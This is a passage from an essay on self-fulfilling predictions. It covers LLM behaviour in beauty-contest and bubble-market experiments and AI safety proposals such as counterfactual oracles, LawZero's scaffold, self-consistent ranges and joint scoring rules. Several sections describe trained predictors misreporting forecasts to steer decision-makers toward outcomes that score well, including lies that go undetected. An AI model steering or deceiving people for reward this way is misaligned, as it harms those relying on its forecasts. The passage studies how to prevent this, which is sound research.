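In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) argues that models mostly retrieve the textbook solutions to well-known games, while people reach their answers through limited calculation. He proposes checking whether a model's answers stay the same when the wording changes and whether they depend on earlier rounds the way people's do. The beauty contest results fit this hypothesis only partly.

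A model that had memorised only the equilibrium would choose 0 against everyone, but Gemini's guesses ranged from near 0 to about 25, depending on its opponents. In a reply that Alekseenko and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4o mini starts from 50, moves to 33 and chooses 22. Those are the standard steps in accounts of how people play, and 22 is close to the guess that beats human players. A model could therefore reach the low twenties by recalling the experiments, just as it could reach 0 by recalling the theory, so neither guess proves that it did the reasoning itself.

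When the researchers reworded Nagel's game with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average rose from 22.2 to 33.5, Gemini's fell from 14.9 to 7.5, and Claude's barely changed. Gemini's average moved closer to the textbook answer, which would be unexpected if the new wording had only made a familiar game harder to recognise.

Saxena and colleagues tested for recall directly by showing each model the market instructions and asking which experiment they came from, what it had found and how high prices had risen in the bubbles. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1 and o3 could identify the experiment, and Gemini 2.5 Flash could describe its main result. None correctly answered that prices had approached 1,000, and most gave estimates between 100 and 300.

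All three models that stayed near 60 therefore had some knowledge of the experiment, but so did o3, which always formed bubbles, and GPT-4.1, whose price kept fluctuating. That knowledge was not enough to produce a forecast of 60. In principle, it wasn't necessary either, because the instructions contained both numbers needed to calculate 60. Recalling what people had done might even have led a model to forecast a bubble.

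When Gemini played among copies of Qwen3-14B, it sometimes referred to the equation for the price, which its instructions never mentioned. This recall gave it an advantage over Qwen3-14B, which showed no sign of knowing the experiment, and weakens the comparison with human participants, who did not have the equation. Qwen3-14B is a better guide to whether a model can produce human-like bubbles without remembering them, and it produced them in every run under the standard settings.

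New games would help separate the two explanations. An experimenter could change the dividend and interest rate so the fundamental value was 87 instead of 60, or invent a guessing rule with no published solution. A model that calculates should still find the answer, while one that relies on memory should do worse.

### Prompted models and trained predictors

In all these experiments, the models adapted only through the information in their prompts. Gemini switched to following the trend because its prompt included the latest prices and its poor earnings. The earnings did not change its parameters, and it started the next market at 60 again.

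A predictor trained on the outcomes of its own forecasts would carry what it learned from one market to the next. Depending on the training method, it might learn to correct its errors or to cause outcomes that make its forecasts score well. The price experiments could not clearly show the second tendency, because an exact forecast earned the maximum whether the price was 60 or 600. Under the usual scoring rules for probabilities, by contrast, an accurate forecast scores better on average when the outcome is nearly certain.

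Developers could still create a feedback loop by choosing between finished models. In the markets with five Qwen copies, Gemini earned about two thirds more than GPT-5 Mini. A developer who compared the two on earnings alone would choose Gemini, the model associated with sharper bubbles.

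## Can training and scoring rules decide which answer is reached?

A developer may not want the choice between a forecast of 10 per cent and one of 90 to depend on a model's starting point or a comparison of scores. Several researchers have proposed ways to settle that choice in advance. Some of their proposals remove the predictor's reward for steering people, and others only stop it from choosing among fixed points. None stops people from acting on a forecast, or weakens the feedback as the long-horizon forecasters did in the chicken markets.

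| Proposal | Can the predictor gain by steering people? | What determines the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Score only the answers that nobody reads | No | What happens when nobody reads it |
| Let a separate program choose the forecast | Training gives no reward for it | A written rule |
| Report a range of probabilities | Training gives no reward for it | The smallest self-consistent range |
| Forecast the result of each possible response | Yes, by making a response look bad | The true chance after each response |
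| Score competing predictors against each other | Not if they have the same information | The true chance after the chosen response |

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke call their design a counterfactual oracle. After the oracle answers a question, a random draw decides what happens to the answer. Usually people read it and the oracle earns nothing. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. If E is 1 when the system hides the answer and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

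E × S(answer, outcome),

where S is a proper scoring rule.

The oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it can't gain by influencing readers. Its best answer is the outcome it expects if the answer stays hidden, and there is only one such answer even if the reaction function has three fixed points. The oracle must not know beforehand which answers people will read, or it would have no reason to get those right. Random closing times serve a similar purpose in self-resolving markets.

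Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, each company earned a fixed profit between 0 and 25. If people read it, the company earned 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts nobody read, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the forecasts people read. For example, a company that would have earned 6 received a forecast of 6, then earned 7.8 when people read the forecast. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

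In other cases, the forecast that is accurate when nobody reads it is also a fixed point. In the earlier hospital example, forecasts of a 30 and a 95 per cent chance of death both came true. If doctors treat patients fully when they see no forecast, a counterfactual oracle learns to say 30 per cent.

The design doesn't depend on rewards. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, explains that a system that only predicts how a sequence of data continues can give the same kind of answer. But both versions learn slowly. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, a hundred questions yield one training example. People must also take the action in question without seeing the answer. For example, an oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if doctors still try it when the forecast is hidden.

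### Is the unread answer the one people need?

Heitzig objects that the counterfactual oracle forecasts the wrong situation, one in which nobody reads its answer. In Heitzig's example, the founder whose investors will read the forecast for her startup has a 40 per cent chance of success if the oracle says nothing. The oracle would therefore announce 40 per cent, but that announcement would lower her chance to 31 per cent.

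The best reply is that people sometimes want this kind of answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want to use its predictions to stop them from coming true. Health officials need to know that an outbreak will happen unless somebody acts, even though their response makes the forecast wrong. The answer is also true of the situation it describes, as long as readers know which situation that is.

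This reply works for warnings but doesn't help the founder much. She may be deciding whether to quit her job, and for that she needs to know her chances after the investors have read the forecast.

### Letting a separate program choose the forecast

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation LawZero, proposes asking a predictor a different hypothetical question, namely how likely an event would be "if you were to output q", for many values of q. Together, the answers give the reaction function. Publishing one of these values of q then makes the premise of that question true, which avoids Heitzig's objection.

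For each q there is one right answer, so the predictor does not choose between fixed points. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) assigns that choice to a separate program called a scaffold. The scaffold searches for a value that the predictor would still give if that value were published. If there are several, the scaffold follows written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. In the hospital example, this rule would favour 30 per cent over 95. If no value qualifies, the scaffold can publish the one that differs least from the forecast the predictor would give after its publication.

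The predictor trains on a fixed dataset, and the effects of its published forecasts never affect its training score. Developers can't use those effects to choose between versions of the model, but they may add what they later observe to a future model's training data. Bengio and colleagues prove that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if dangerous predictors are rare at every level of accuracy and training does not happen to favour them. A working system would still have to meet those conditions.

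A written rule can also lead to a bad choice. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the forecast that "commits the least about the future". If that means the forecast closest to even odds, a newspaper following the rule would announce a 60 per cent chance of a bank run, which is the unstable fixed point.

The predictor also has to learn the reaction function, but outcomes can be observed only for published forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues say that accurately evaluating what would happen under other forecasts is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

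A small error in the predictor's estimate of the reaction function can cause a large error in the fixed point it finds. If the estimate is too high by d, and the reaction function has slope s, the fixed point is too high by about d/(1 − s). With a slope of 0.95, as in the Amsterdam markets with positive feedback, an error of 1 moves the fixed point by 20.

### Reporting a range instead of a number

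Heitzig doesn't want to remove the oracle's influence, since people consult an oracle to act on what it tells them. But Heitzig worries that a capable system might learn to exploit any freedom to choose among fixed points. Heitzig's oracle therefore reports a set of probabilities, using a rule that leaves it nothing to choose.

Requiring only that the set contain the true probability, once people have heard the set, is too weak. In the startup example, the set containing only 0.1 meets this requirement, and so does the set containing only 0.9, so the oracle would still have to choose. The range from 0 to 1 always meets it but gives the founder no information.

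Heitzig's stronger rule considers what people do with a set after hearing it. The founder might hear "10 to 40 per cent", take it to mean 25, and act on that. Let f(C′) be her chance of success when people act on a set C′. A set C is strongly self-consistent if

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C},

where C′ stands for every part of C that people might adopt. This includes the empty set, which represents getting no answer. Under this rule, no way of narrowing the set down can make it wrong, and every number in the set can come about.

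Many sets may satisfy the rule, but the oracle reports the one that lies inside all the others. Enlarging a set gives people more ways to narrow it down, so it can only add possible outcomes, and the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that any process of this kind has a smallest fixed point. To find it, the oracle starts with the founder's chance if it reports nothing, adds her chance if people act on that number, and keeps adding the results of every possible way to narrow the set. If the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, the process stops at once with a single number.

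The smallest set can have gaps, so Heitzig also considers a version that reports only intervals. The answer is then easy to calculate under two conditions:

- The outcome changes continuously with a single announced number, and a higher number never lowers it.
- Announcing a range never leads to an outcome outside those that its individual numbers would produce.

Heitzig proves that the smallest interval then runs from the no-information baseline to the fixed point reached by starting there and repeatedly asking what the chance would be if the last answer were announced. The founder's baseline is 0.40. Announcing 0.40 gives a true chance of 0.31, announcing 0.31 gives 0.23, and further rounds give 0.17, 0.14 and 0.12, approaching 0.10. The oracle therefore reports "10 to 40 per cent".

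The interval from 0.10 to 0.40 is the smallest that works. It has to include 0.40, the outcome without an answer, and therefore 0.31, then 0.23, and so on down to 0.10. It doesn't need to extend further, because every number in it leads to an outcome between 0.10 and 0.31.

The same arithmetic shows a weakness in Heitzig's interval. Once people act on the answer, the founder's chance can't be above 31 per cent, so the top of the interval applies only if she never asked. Heitzig rejects that case as an answer but still uses it to set one end of the interval.

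In Heitzig's full example, wide ranges also unsettle the founder, which pulls her chance towards 40 per cent. This breaks the second condition, but the interval stays the same because 40 is already in it. Her chance after hearing "10 to 40 per cent" is about 22 per cent.

The founder may have a more serious complaint that the range omits 90 per cent, even though that would have been her chance if the oracle had announced it. Heitzig considers the omission correct, because someone who starts at 40 would never reach 90 by asking repeatedly. An alternative rule reports the smallest self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every fixed point, which for the startup is 10 to 90 per cent. This range treats the fixed points equally but gives her little guidance, and her chance after hearing it is about 41 per cent. Either rule determines the oracle's answer, but somebody has to decide which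 rule to use.

The narrower rule is also sensitive to the baseline. A baseline of 79 per cent gives a range of 10 to 79, and a baseline of 81 gives a range of 81 to 90. A small error in estimating what would happen without a forecast can therefore turn a discouraging answer into an encouraging one.

A self-consistent set exists even where no single forecast is correct, but it may be useless. In the Covid example, an outbreak happens without a forecast, so the set must include 1. A forecast of 1 prevents the outbreak, so the set must also include 0. The interval version would be "0 to 100 per cent".

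Heitzig presents the rule as a possible addition to Bengio and colleagues' design. The predictor would estimate a single probability for each hypothetical report, so developers could train it with an ordinary scoring rule, and the scaffold would calculate the range. But the rule doesn't specify which number to pick if the scaffold must publish only one.

### Forecasting the result of each response

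The set for the outbreak is useless because it combines two very different situations. Boeken and colleagues separate them with conditional forecasts, one for each response the authorities might make. They prove that if we know which things affect which, but not how strongly, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response. If it does, there is exactly one correct forecast.

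Real forecasts often fail this test. A frightening Covid forecast may keep people at home whatever the authorities decide, so the forecaster would have to specify the public's behaviour too. For a bank, the response that matters is how many depositors withdraw their money. A run is almost certain if 40 per cent of them do, but that doesn't tell a depositor how likely a run is.

Even when the theorem applies, ordinary scoring rules can reward lies. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. One option succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time, and a decision-maker picks whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker picks the first option, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster gives the first option only a 20 per cent chance, the decision-maker picks the second,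 and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19. The lie goes undetected because the first option is never tried.

Boeken and colleagues discuss several fixes, including rewarding the forecaster for how well the decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. This requires that the decision-maker can put a value on every outcome and that the bonus is smaller than the difference in value between the options.

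Another repair is to choose at random, giving every option some chance, and to divide each score by the probability of the option chosen. If an option with a 1 per cent chance is chosen, its score is therefore multiplied by a hundred. The decision-maker must be willing to take bad options occasionally, which would be unacceptable in many hospitals.

A third repair penalises only the forecaster's error and ignores how uncertain the event is. Suppose the forecaster announces a probability p for n similar cases, and the event happens in a fraction m of them. The penalty is

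(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for chance variation in m. For many films like the one in the earlier example, the expected penalty under this rule is 0.0144 for announcing the exaggerated 80 per cent and zero for announcing an honest 60 per cent, so the forecaster no longer gains by making success more certain.

This approach works for a hospital with many similar patients, but a particular bank either has a run or doesn't. The approach also leaves the choice of fixed point open. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent for the bank would all have an expected penalty of zero. The exponential scoring rule for two outcomes does rank them differently, but it favours the 90 per cent forecast.

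### Making predictors compete

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes a fix in which two or more predictors forecast the result of each option. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. This method needs neither random choices nor a value for every outcome.

In Hudson's example, a certain type of intensive care patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying with normal care and a 20 per cent chance with extra care. A single predictor that maximised its expected score would falsely report that extra care raised the risk above 90 per cent. The hospital would then give normal care, and the predictor's expected Brier penalty would be 0.09, compared with 0.16 if it had reported the true risks and the patient had received extra care.

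Suppose two predictors both forecast that 95 per cent of patients would die with extra care. They tie, so each scores zero. If one switches to the true figure of 20 per cent, and the hospital acts on the more favourable forecast for each option, the patient gets extra care. The accurate predictor's penalty is 0.16 and the other's is about 0.72, so the accurate one gains 0.56. Giving the same false forecast is therefore not an equilibrium. A predictor also gains nothing by steering the hospital towards more predictable patients, because this reduces both penalties by the same amount.

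Hudson proves that honest forecasting is an equilibrium under this arrangement, and that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the option they would choose if they knew the true probabilities. Among scoring rules that treat all predictors, options and outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. Forecasts are guaranteed to be accurate only for the option the decision-maker takes. Predictors may still be somewhat wrong about the others, although a rival can improve its score by exposing a large enough lie.

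The options also need to be specific. If a professor asks for forecasts about restaurants but not dishes, a predictor can still influence which dish she orders. Listing every dish makes the list very long, but Hudson shows that the decision-maker can repeatedly split it in half and ask which half leads to the better result, so ten comparisons are enough for 1,024 options.

The preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A simulated decision-maker favoured the actions with the best predicted results. During training, the models could learn from how their forecasts affected its decisions, a signal that a stop-gradient would normally block.

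Without competition, the models steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions, so they became very accurate about whichever action it took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy rose both for the action taken and across all eight, and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

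Competition also reduced steering in models that had already learned it. Training a model against an exact copy of itself worked about as well as blocking the effect of its forecasts on the decision. Training it against a slightly different version worked faster and better. Hudson suspects that disagreements between the two versions led the decision-maker to try more actions.

These were small simulations, and the theorems assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Suppose an informed predictor competes with one that always forecasts 50 per cent, and the hospital averages their forecasts. The uninformed predictor's penalty is 0.25 whatever happens, so it no longer cancels the benefit of an easier outcome. The informed predictor scores 0.09 if it is honest. If it again forecasts 95 per cent for extra care, the averages are 72.5 per cent with extra care and 70 per cent without,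 so the hospital gives normal care and the informed predictor scores 0.16.

### When several predictors answer the same question

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that a counterfactual oracle fails if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* also lists interactions between oracles as one factor that determines whether the design is safe.

In the company example, suppose two firms each run a counterfactual oracle, each hides 1 per cent of its answers at random, and investors respond to whatever forecasts they can see. When the first oracle's answer is hidden, investors can nearly always see the second's, and vice versa, so each oracle trains on outcomes that the other helped to cause. For the company that would have earned 6 without any forecast, both oracles eventually forecast about 10.4, almost exactly the self-fulfilling answer of 10.5.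 The firms could prevent this by using the same random draw, so that both answers were hidden together, but competing firms would have to agree to do so.

Competition has a different problem when the forecasts are numbers, because the equilibria can depend on how many forecasters compete. Hudson's theorems concern decisions between options, but the same scoring could apply to two newspapers' forecasts of a bank run. Suppose depositors respond to the average of the two. If one newspaper forecasts 10 per cent and the other 90, the average is 50 and the true chance is 47.6. This is closer to 10, so the first newspaper wins. With two newspapers, 10 per cent beats every other forecast, so it is the only equilibrium. With three, 90 per cent is also an equilibrium, because one newspaper can't pull the average down far enough to win with a lower forecast.

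Bengio and colleagues leave to future work how several predictors would interact under the LawZero design. Heitzig's rule assumes one oracle and one reaction function. If two oracles reported ranges, each would have to predict how people would respond to both reports.

Human readers can also undo the effect of a design by learning how it works. Suppose investors notice that companies always earn 30 per cent more than the counterfactual oracle forecasts. When it forecasts 6 for a company, they expect 7.8, and if they respond to that expectation as they did to the forecast, the company earns about 8.9. If they allow for that too, it earns about 9.5, and further corrections bring earnings closer to 10.5. Investors who reason only a step or two ahead would stop well short of that. The oracle doesn't control where they stop, and if there were several fixed points, the investors' expectations would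 determine which one they approached.
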